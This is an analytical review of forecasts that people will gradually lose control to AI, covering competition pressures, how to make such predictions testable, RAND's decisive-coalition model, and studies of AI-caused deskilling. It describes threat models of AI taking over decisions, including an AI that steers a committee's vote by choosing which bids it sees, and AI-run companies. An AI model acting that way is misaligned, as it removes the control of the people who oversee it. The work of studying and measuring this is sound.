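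On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to write the rules and that nobody has decided whether they will be binding. The agreement is a more definite commitment than the one in Shenzhen, but it doesn't yet limit what armies can delegate. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

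On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only with adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The plan too is only an intention, and within days Anthropic criticized its suggested measure, how well a model predicts text. Even if every company agreed, the limits would cap AI's abilities without restricting what people let it do, so AI could stay within generous limits and still replace most clerks.

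Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recently denied that he or his company supports handing control of humanity's future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial but says that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. That opposition would matter a great deal if the idea were put to a vote, but the gradual forecast involves no such vote.

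Earlier disputes help explain why data centres met more effective opposition than delegation did. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) compared many cases and found that pressure works best when people can see who caused the harm, the institution has a workable alternative, and somebody can enforce the change. The dispute over Britain's school exam grades in 2020 met these conditions. After a formula lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers in England had proposed for school-leavers, students protested, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

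Unlike a gradual loss of influence, a data centre also has an address, an owner and an obvious alternative, which is not to build it. By the time people notice that they have lost influence, the alternative may be to rehire and retrain thousands of staff. This counts against Jedlička's argument, because people may put most of their energy into fighting the harms they can see.

### Whether those who hold back can last

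Writing before Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would resist. They answered that competition could discourage resistance, because a newspaper that insists on human reporters may go bankrupt and a country that insists on human officers may fear losing a war. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that when governments see AI as a source of national power, opponents can portray any slowdown as weakness.

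They also expect protest to lose force. A government with enough AI surveillance could predict unrest and break it up before it put pressure on anyone. If so, people have the best chance of resisting early, when there is still little for them to object to.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) reports that standard safeguards slowed institutional disempowerment in its modelling but did not prevent it. One reason it gives is that people may already have lost the expertise they need to contest an AI's decisions. The result depends on the model's assumption about how much expertise people have lost, which is disputed.

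Narayanan and Kapoor give the best answer to the competition argument. Mines, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by cutting corners on safety, and stopped when regulators made them pay for the harm. Among makers of driverless cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise and Uber, whose poor safety records hurt them. They argue that countries also have less reason to race than people think, because a country that uses unsafe AI mostly harms itself. But they leave out military AI, where competition is fiercest. Their argument is also about accidents, so it may not apply to a company that replaces its clerks with software that works well.

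Regulators could still penalise companies for removing people, but the price would keep rising. Suppose automating a decision saves an insurer an amount a each year, and a regulator catches it with probability p and fines it F. Breaking the rule doesn't pay as long as

pF > a

If breaking a rule saves $2 million and the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine must exceed $8 million to deter it. If better AI raises the saving to $10 million, the fine must exceed $40 million. It is unclear whether governments will keep making their rules stricter as obeying them becomes more expensive.

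The best way to decide between the two sides is to see whether rules that require human decisions last. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional, rather than AI alone, make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues should expect such rules to disappear, or become a formality, as AI gets cheaper and better. Jedlička, Narayanan and Kapoor should expect at least some to survive and spread, and the companies that obey them to stay in business.

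The test has to include organizations with strong rivals, some of them abroad. New York's schools could keep their ban for decades without losing many pupils to schools that allow AI, so the ban's survival would be little evidence about the effects of competition. If exporters, banks and armies also kept people in charge for years while their rivals automated, and did not fall behind, that would be strong evidence against the competition argument. If they automated one after another despite public support for holding out, that would count strongly against Jedlička's argument.

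## How a prediction of lost control can be turned into a test

The two sides expect different things to happen to California's rule on health insurers, so what happens to it can help settle the dispute. Predictions about losing control to AI rarely come with a test like that, and many are consistent with any outcome.

### Why many predictions cannot fail

The prediction that people will gradually lose control of their lives to AI is hard to test because it has no date or threshold. If people still seem to be in control in 2040, the forecaster can answer that the process is slow. If a tenth of a woman's decisions pass through an AI system, readers may disagree about whether she has already lost control or has hardly begun to.

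The word "people" is also too vague to test, so a forecaster has to specify who will lose control, and over what. Suppose a minister replaces her officials with software that does exactly what she tells it. The officials have lost influence and she has gained it, so a forecaster could score this as a human loss or a human gain.

Some writers also treat good results as a sign of hidden decline. QOSHE's *Agency Decay and the Risk of AI's Asymptomatic Harms* (2026), a repost of a column by Walther, warns that output can rise and errors fall while a worker's capacity to think and judge "quietly thins out". More errors would presumably have counted as decline too. Hidden decline is possible, but testing for it requires a direct measure. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, but a doctor can measure it with a cuff. Walther needs a similar measure, such as a test of how well the worker manages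 without AI.

An observation E supports a forecast F over a rival forecast R only if E is more likely when F is true, so that

P(E | F) / P(E | R) > 1

Kulveit and colleagues think people could get richer while losing influence. Narayanan and Kapoor could also expect people to get richer, but to stay in charge. If both sides give a 90% chance to rising incomes over the next decade, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, and rising incomes are not evidence for either view.

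Predictions of lost control are hard to test partly because there is no agreed definition of gradual disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers still need a formal framework that defines it, even for military systems alone. The paper also lists research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues, which include distinguishing AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which the damage becomes critical.

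### Critch's dates and probabilities

Andrew Critch, co-author of the "production web" story, estimated in an October 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, that humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI.

He divided the other 85% between two routes to extinction. He gave 35% to people losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He placed 28 of those 35 points before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He gave the other 50% to people surviving the arrival of AGI and then gradually ceding control of the Earth to it, until pollution, exhausted resources or war killed them. He placed 40 of those 50 points between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

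Critch confirmed in the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another copy of the post, that the two routes don't overlap, so the figures can be added. If people get past the first danger, 65 percentage points remain, and 50 of those lead to extinction. This implies, though he didn't say so, a probability of about 77% that a gradual loss would then kill everyone.

Critch's forecast can turn out wrong, but it is hard to learn from it in time. His dates for losing control mark when extinction becomes inevitable, and people alive in 2035 might not be able to tell whether that moment had passed. The deaths themselves would be obvious, but nobody would be left to score the forecast. Critch gave survival a 15% chance, so if people are still alive in 2051, that will favour a rival who gave it a 99% chance by 6.6 to 1. This would be good evidence, but it would come a quarter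 of a century too late to help anyone decide what to do.

He also asked readers to treat the forecast as conditional and to change it if they could, so he could explain survival by saying that people had listened. But he thinks the best help against the gradual route would be worldwide coordination to protect industries that serve people and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. If people survive without any such coordination, that should count more heavily against the forecast.

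Parts of his reasoning could be tested now. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls "successionism", and to grow more powerful as it happens. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. An anonymous survey could check this estimate. He also expects mining, construction, freight and other industries that machines need to flourish while industries that serve only people languish, but he doesn't give a figure for how far the industries serving only people would have to shrink.

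### What forecasters are betting on

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to turn fears about AI into questions that people could eventually answer. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, in interviews which events would most change their minds about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions from the answers, and eight superforecasters rated how informative the questions were. An event scored well if it would change the raters' minds a lot and had a fair chance of happening.

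One of the best-rated questions was whether "administrative disempowerment" would happen by 2030. The answer is yes if AI systems in any country do at least one of these things:

- keep at least 1% of the population, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, from being used by their owners for a year
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
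- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for a year

Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* has a date and several thresholds, and people can bet play money on the outcome. The price implied a 34% chance, but only a handful of people had traded. One of them objected that most people would take "administrative disempowerment" to mean something closer to an AI taking over a government.

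The thresholds are also close to what ordinary bureaucracy already does. Manifold notes that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime, which is more than 1% of the British population if each account belonged to a different person. Had fraud software done the freezing and kept it up for a year, the answer would have been yes, even with banks and regulators fully in charge. But a housing office whose staff sign whatever the software drafts would not count unless it turned away enough people.

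Other open questions miss gradual change for the simpler reason that they count only sudden changes. Eleven forecasters on Metaculus gave a 6% chance that employment in American finance and professional services would drop by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. The question would still resolve as "no" if employment fell by 0.9% every month for three years, which would destroy more than a quarter of the jobs.

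Manifold's *Will major institutions call human labor “uncompetitive” vs AI in some domain* gives a 73% chance by the end of 2040, again with very few traders. They are betting on what institutions will write. Machines made human labour uncompetitive decades ago in some narrow kinds of work, such as arithmetic.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, address control more directly. They give a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems will be running a business with at least ten human employees and more than $10 million in annual revenue, in a role much like a chief executive's. They give a 75% chance that by the end of 2035 AI will entirely operate a $100 billion company. Any remaining employees would be there only to satisfy the law or as figureheads, and the company could sack them all without much effect on its value.

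That last condition is unusually good because it tests whether the company needs anyone. But it doesn't test whether the owners could still change what the company does, which Davidson and Kulveit disagree about. Predictions about AI's abilities are much easier to score. Ren and Khoja gave a 90% chance that by March 2027 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours means that prediction came true early.

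Even good questions may not bring worried experts and sceptical forecasters closer together soon. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* looked for events by 2030 that would explain why the two groups disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. A typical pair, one from each group, was 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Much of the disagreement is evidently about what happens after 2030, so a test that resolves in 2030 can make a forecast look more or less likely without settling whether it is right.

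### Rewriting a vague prediction

Many predictions in the news resemble this one: "AI will gradually take over decisions until officials are only signing them." The housing office can again serve as an example, with invented numbers.

The first job is to say whose decisions are meant. "Officials" could become housing officers in England's 30 largest councils, and the decisions could be those on who gets a council flat. "Only signing" needs a measure, such as the share of AI drafts that officers approve without changing anything. It also needs a threshold, say 98%, and "gradually" needs a date. The prediction then reads:

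> In 2030, officers in at least half of England's 30 largest councils will approve at least 98% of AI-drafted housing decisions unchanged.

A critic who expects people to supervise AI actively might predict less than 90% in at least half of the councils. Any other result would be a draw. The two of them should also agree beforehand on who collects the figures and what happens if most councils don't use AI for this.

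Probabilities let us learn something even from a single result. Suppose the forecaster gives her prediction a 70% chance of coming true and the critic gives it 20%. Someone who had considered them equally credible should favour the forecaster by 3.5 to 1 if the prediction comes true, and the critic by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, if it doesn't.

The prediction covers only one stage of the wider forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which people transfer authority to AI, lose meaningful agency, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. It argues that each step needs separate evidence, because people who delegate may still have the right to decide, other suppliers, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Officers who sign every draft have transferred work, but whether the council has lost anything depends on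 why they sign.

### Why figures on AI use are not enough

An officer may leave an AI's draft unchanged because she has stopped reading or because there is nothing wrong with it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem with many proposed measures of lost control. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they aren't necessarily disempowered in any important sense, and many would be delighted with the help. The share of code written by AI would rise whether AI was helping programmers build what they wanted or making them build what it suggested.

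The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, asking whether they feel disempowered, or checking whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind has more power over the result than one who types prompts and picks the nicest picture. A powerful machine is little use to people who don't understand it, just as a remote control for the entire universe would be little use to somebody who didn't know what the buttons did. A commenter gives the example of the piano, which lets musicians do more because its interface suits human hands. Sharma and colleagues also looked at how people used AI rather than how much they used it.

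*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Like other formal measures, this definition does not count how much the person uses AI. A programmer who delegates all her coding to AI therefore gains power if she can now build more kinds of software. But the paper does not examine how people affect one another's power, which matters a great deal to workers and voters.

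*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formula for one person who takes advice from an AI. In slightly simplified notation it is

D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(with advice, t)]

V measures how well things go, judged by the goals the person had at the start. The first term is what she could then have attained without an adviser, and the second is what she can expect at time t if she keeps responding to the advice. Suppose a saver could have reached 60 points alone and expects 75 with advice. D is 60 − 75 = −15, so the adviser has made her better off. If the adviser later steers her into products that leave her expecting 50, D rises to 10, even if she takes just as much advice as before.

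The advantage of measuring against her starting position is that the standard doesn't drop if she forgets how to manage money. It would drop if the formula compared her with what she could now manage alone. The formula doesn't cover an adviser who changes her goals, which the paper leaves to future work.

A good indicator therefore has to measure what people can bring about, judged by the standards they had before they started using AI. It needs a comparison with earlier results or with similar people who don't use AI. It should also distinguish between the AI getting better and the people getting worse. And somebody has to be able to collect it while there is still time to respond.

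The 98% prediction fails on most of these counts, but it can be fixed by planting errors for officers to find. An auditor mixes wrong drafts in with the AI's real ones, with a safeguard so that no applicant suffers, and counts how many the officers catch. The auditor also plants errors in drafts written by colleagues. If officers catch 70% of their colleagues' errors and 30% of the AI's, their checking has weakened for AI drafts. If they catch 30% of both, the problem may predate the AI. The improved prediction might be that by the end of 2030, officers in at least half of the councils will catch less than half as large a share of errors in AI drafts as in colleagues' drafts. The critic would expect the two shares to be about equal.

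In reply to the post, a reader argued that planting errors mostly reveals the failures an auditor already expects. Oversight can also fail because an institution doesn't want to acknowledge errors. A manager may be slow to act on an error that an officer correctly reported, or ignore it because admitting it could bring a lawsuit. For instance, the test would miss the case of the water chemist whose managers overrule her.

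Alert officers don't matter for their own sake either if the council still gets what it wants, so a second test could start from the council's goals. Suppose the councillors vote to give families with a disabled child higher priority, and an independent panel checks a sample of decisions six months later. If 95% follow the new rule, the council still controls its housing policy in that respect, however much of the work it has delegated. If only 60% do and nobody can correct the rest, the council has lost some control, even if the queue is shorter than before.

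### Who can decide: RAND's model

Groups make many of the most important decisions, so testing individual officers isn't enough. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track how much of a group's power to decide remains with people. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

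The central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of members whose agreement is enough to fix the group's decision. If they all want something, it happens, however the others vote. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition with nobody to spare, so if any one member leaves, the rest can no longer decide on their own. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which sets of members can decide
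- the size of the minimal coalitions, or how few members it takes
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people.

A committee of five that decides by majority makes this easier to see. Any three members can decide, and so can any four or all five, which gives 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of three are the minimal ones. If the committee has h humans and a AI systems, the number of minimal coalitions with exactly k humans is

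C(h, k) × C(a, 3 − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. Replacing the humans one at a time gives these results.

| Humans | AIs | Minimal coalitions with three humans | With two humans | With one human | With no humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
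| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Human power falls unevenly as AIs replace humans one seat at a time. The first replacement cuts the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. With three humans and two AIs, the humans can still decide without any AI's consent, but only if all three agree. With two humans and three AIs, the AIs can decide alone.

If the committee also chooses its own members by majority, the third AI seat matters most. Before an AI takes that seat, the humans could unite and vote the AIs off. Afterwards, they would need at least one AI's support to get the seats back. A monitor who counted only seats would miss this difference, because each step adds one AI seat.

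Moon and Boudreaux call this replacement of members AI enfranchisement, because AI systems gain decision-making power. In human disenfranchisement, people lose their places and AI systems don't fill them. If the committee shrinks from five humans to three, the minimal coalition falls from three people to two. If it shrinks to one, that person decides everything, and AI has no vote even if it drafts every paper she reads. In the remaining route, agenda control, AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide.

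The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Monitors can measure the distance to that state. But a human dictator also meets this condition, and so does a jury that must be unanimous, since its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. The end state means that people have lost control to AI only if the coalition contains no people, so the test must also check who or what is in it.

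Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for elections, military decisions and vital infrastructure. The table shows that a committee of five could have at most two AI members if every minimal coalition had to include at least one human, and only one if every minimal coalition had to have a human majority.

### When an AI chooses the options

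Suppose the committee keeps its five human members, who have to choose one of ten water suppliers for the town. An AI reads the ten bids and picks two for the committee to vote on. The count above stays the same, with ten minimal coalitions made up entirely of humans.

The AI still has great power over the result. If majority votes would rank the bids in a consistent order from first to tenth, and members vote for the bid they prefer, the AI can get the fourth-ranked bid accepted by pairing it with the fifth. It can do the same for any bid except the tenth, which would lose to all the others. The members will cast real votes, perhaps after a lively debate, and may never learn that they would all have preferred a bid they didn't see.

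Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a separate route to lost control, and they recommend evaluations that measure when AI systems shape the available alternatives. The coalition count can also detect agenda control if an analyst includes the selection of bids as well as the final vote. To guarantee that a particular bid wins, a group then needs three humans to vote for it and the AI to put it forward. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but each now consists of three humans and the AI, so the number of all-human coalitions drops from ten to zero.

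The answer depends on where the analyst thinks the decision begins. This is awkward because somebody always narrows the options before a vote, and in most organisations it used to be a junior official. To find out how much the AI's selection matters, an auditor could give a second committee all ten bids and record how often it chose one the AI had left out. The town could also let any member put a rejected bid back on the ballot, although the member would need to know the bid existed.

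### Votes and influence

Few decisions have a voting rule as clear as the committee's. A housing officer who signs an AI's draft is, on paper, a decisive coalition of one. A company board may have the authority to overrule its AI systems but fear that doing so would hurt the share price. Nobody votes on general wage levels or on which songs become popular, so for much of the economy and culture an analyst would first have to invent the members and the voting rule.

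The count also treats members' votes as independent, but two AI members that run on the same model may always vote together. If they do, and each of the three humans on their committee is equally likely to vote either way, the AI pair loses only when all three humans oppose it. It therefore has a 7 in 8 chance of being on the winning side, while a member of a committee of five independent voters has only an 11 in 16 chance. The count can also overstate AI control. An AI member that votes as the mayor instructs gives her a second vote, so in practice it should be counted as a human member.

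Even a clear rule shows only who is allowed to decide. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in working out causes from data to analyse a policy with an AI agent. At four points the specialists had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists had the final say, so Moon and Boudreaux's measures would count these decisions as entirely human, but they went with the agent's preference 86% of the time.

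The coin flip also suggests a measure of influence that could stand beside the coalition count:

I = P(choose A | AI favours A) − P(choose A | AI favours B)

The influence score, I, would be 0 if the specialists ignored the agent and 1 if they always followed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues found 0.72. This is clearer evidence of influence than a high rate of agreement, which might only mean that the AI and the specialists had good reasons to reach the same view. The test works only where at least two choices are acceptable, because nobody should randomly decide whether an AI recommends the right dose. Following the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, so the score doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

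### Agency audits and warning signs

New AI models are tested for whether they could help with a cyberattack or increase biological risks, but Boudreaux told RAND there had been no way to assess what they do to human agency. His team is therefore developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making where people use it.

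Based on Moon and Boudreaux's recommendations, an audit might record how many people remain in decisive coalitions, how strongly the AI influences the outcome, and which alternatives it keeps from the people who decide. Repeating the audit over several years would matter more than any single score, since each change may look harmless on its own. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which takes expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation. Counting votes wouldn't show whether the housing office could do this, but the office could test it by processing a week's applications by hand.

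For warning signs, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. All of these are fairly easy to record, but the override rate is the easiest to misread. Ignoring cases in which an officer wrongly changes a good draft,

override rate = share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that officers catch

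Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and officers catch 80% of them, so the override rate is 8%. Some years later, the rate has fallen to 1.6%. The software may have improved, so that only 2% of drafts are wrong and officers still catch 80% of them, leaving errors in 0.4% of all decisions. Or 10% of drafts may still be wrong and officers now catch only 16% of them, leaving errors in 8.4% of decisions. The override rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so an audit also needs planted errors or an independent check of some of the drafts.

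Very short review times are harder to explain away. An officer who has to approve 150 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day has three minutes for each. If it takes eight minutes to read an applicant's file, she can't be checking most of the drafts, however skilled or conscientious she is. Longer review times wouldn't prove that she was checking, because she could spend the time on something else.

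How much authority an AI has affects how easily people can stop using it. If the software only sorts applications, the office can go back to sorting them by date the next morning. But the office would have to find people for several jobs at once if the software also drafts the decisions, answers appeals and schedules the repairs. A useful record would therefore include both how many jobs the software does and how long the office would need to take each one back.

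## Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

The housing office can go back to processing applications by hand only if its staff still know how. To find out whether AI has weakened a skill, researchers have to test its users without it. They also have to compare those users with similar people who never had the AI, because practice and tiredness change scores too.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do unaided at the start and K₁ for what she can do unaided later. A good experiment then estimates

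effect of AI = (K₁ − K₀ with AI) − (K₁ − K₀ without AI)

Suppose trainee accountants score 40 out of 100 before a course. Those who use AI on the course score 55 at the end, and the others score 70. The AI users gained 15 points and the others gained 30, so the effect of AI is −15, although everyone improved. Now suppose experienced accountants start at 90. Those who use AI fall to 75 and the others stay at 90, so the effect is again −15.

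The experienced accountants have lost a skill, but they can probably regain it with practice, since people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. The trainees never learned it and may not know they lack it. If no trainees learn it, nobody will be left to teach it once the experienced accountants retire.

### Doctors who may have lost a skill

Most of the direct evidence about losing a skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found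 at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the next three months they had the software on some days, and they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it.

The fall is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season or a different mix of patients might explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the fall. The study's researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could produce this pattern, because a centre whose rate was high partly by luck in one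 three-month period will usually have a lower rate in the next.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

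| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's unaided rate changed by more than chance could explain. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two did about the same.

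This doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some damage. Three of them also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when their figures were collected, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may wear off. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Budzyń and colleagues think regular users become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. If so, these doctors still know how to find adenomas but look less carefully without it. Their patients would still be worse off,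 but reminding the doctors to concentrate might help more than retraining them.

### Learners who never acquire one

Most experiments have tested people who were learning something new. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a test on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third group had a tutor built on the same model, GPT-4. The tutor's prompt included the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without giving the answers away.

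During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the test, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. Pupils without AI averaged only 32 out of 100, so the chatbot lowered scores by about 5 points. Judged by the practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed excellent.

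The pupils with the chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the test.

When researchers sent the chatbot the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. These mistakes may not explain the pupils' poor test results. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the team found no clear sign that the chatbot's faulty reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching test problem. They concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch.

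The test came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils learned from a single lesson. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, and the experiment can't show which of these differences protected the pupils.

Adults can miss out on learning at work in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. In a quiz afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%, Lenharo reports. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not save significant time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes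 writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four, who kept asking it to find or fix their mistakes, were the slowest and averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work, so those who did well may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

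The pilot studies show how hard it has become to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to a recruitment platform that let them record people's screens. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the effect of AI, because some people in the "no AI" group will have used it.

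### Ten minutes of help

In three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, Liu and colleagues found that people did worse and gave up more often after losing AI help. One group could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar, which then disappeared without warning. Everyone did the last three problems unaided and could skip any of them.

| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
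|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers screened people with a test beforehand instead, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

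The participants probably didn't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Those who had used AI had less practice just before the final problems, and they may have had less patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that when people get used to answers that take seconds, doing the work themselves starts to feel too slow. In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, the first author, Grace Liu, said she was concerned about losing "the productive struggle that builds skill over time". But the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by giving up. People with more at stake, such as an accountant with a tax deadline, might be more persistent. Because the researchers tested people immediately, they also don't know whether the effect lasted even an hour.

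How people used the AI seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Those who had access to the AI but said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without AI. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their skill with fractions, so some of these differences must come from chance or from differences between the people who chose each way of using it.

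### Essays and brain recordings

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a much-reported study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people with scalp electrodes while they wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 of them used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

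These results describe people who were using ChatGPT or had just finished, so they are not evidence of a lost skill. Only in a fourth session, which 18 people attended, did some ChatGPT users write without it. Those users still had weaker brain connectivity in some frequency bands.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a reliable study of this kind would need about 159 people. They also criticised the original researchers for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the recordings without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for chance results. The original paper is inconsistent about whether former ChatGPT users or people who had switched to ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately in the fourth session. Weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or attention rather than less thinking. The fourth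 session also lacked a group that wrote about a familiar topic again with the same tool as before.

The difficulty with quoting is more believable, because people tend to forget sentences they did not write. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found something similar in 55 students. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI users could not recall any of their code, compared with 4% of the others. The AI users also did worse on the retention quiz as a whole. But students who can't recall a line of their code may still be able to write new code.

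### What surveys can't show

Two surveys are often cited alongside these experiments. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students and, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), proposed a "cognitive debt cycle" that works much like Walther's agency decay.

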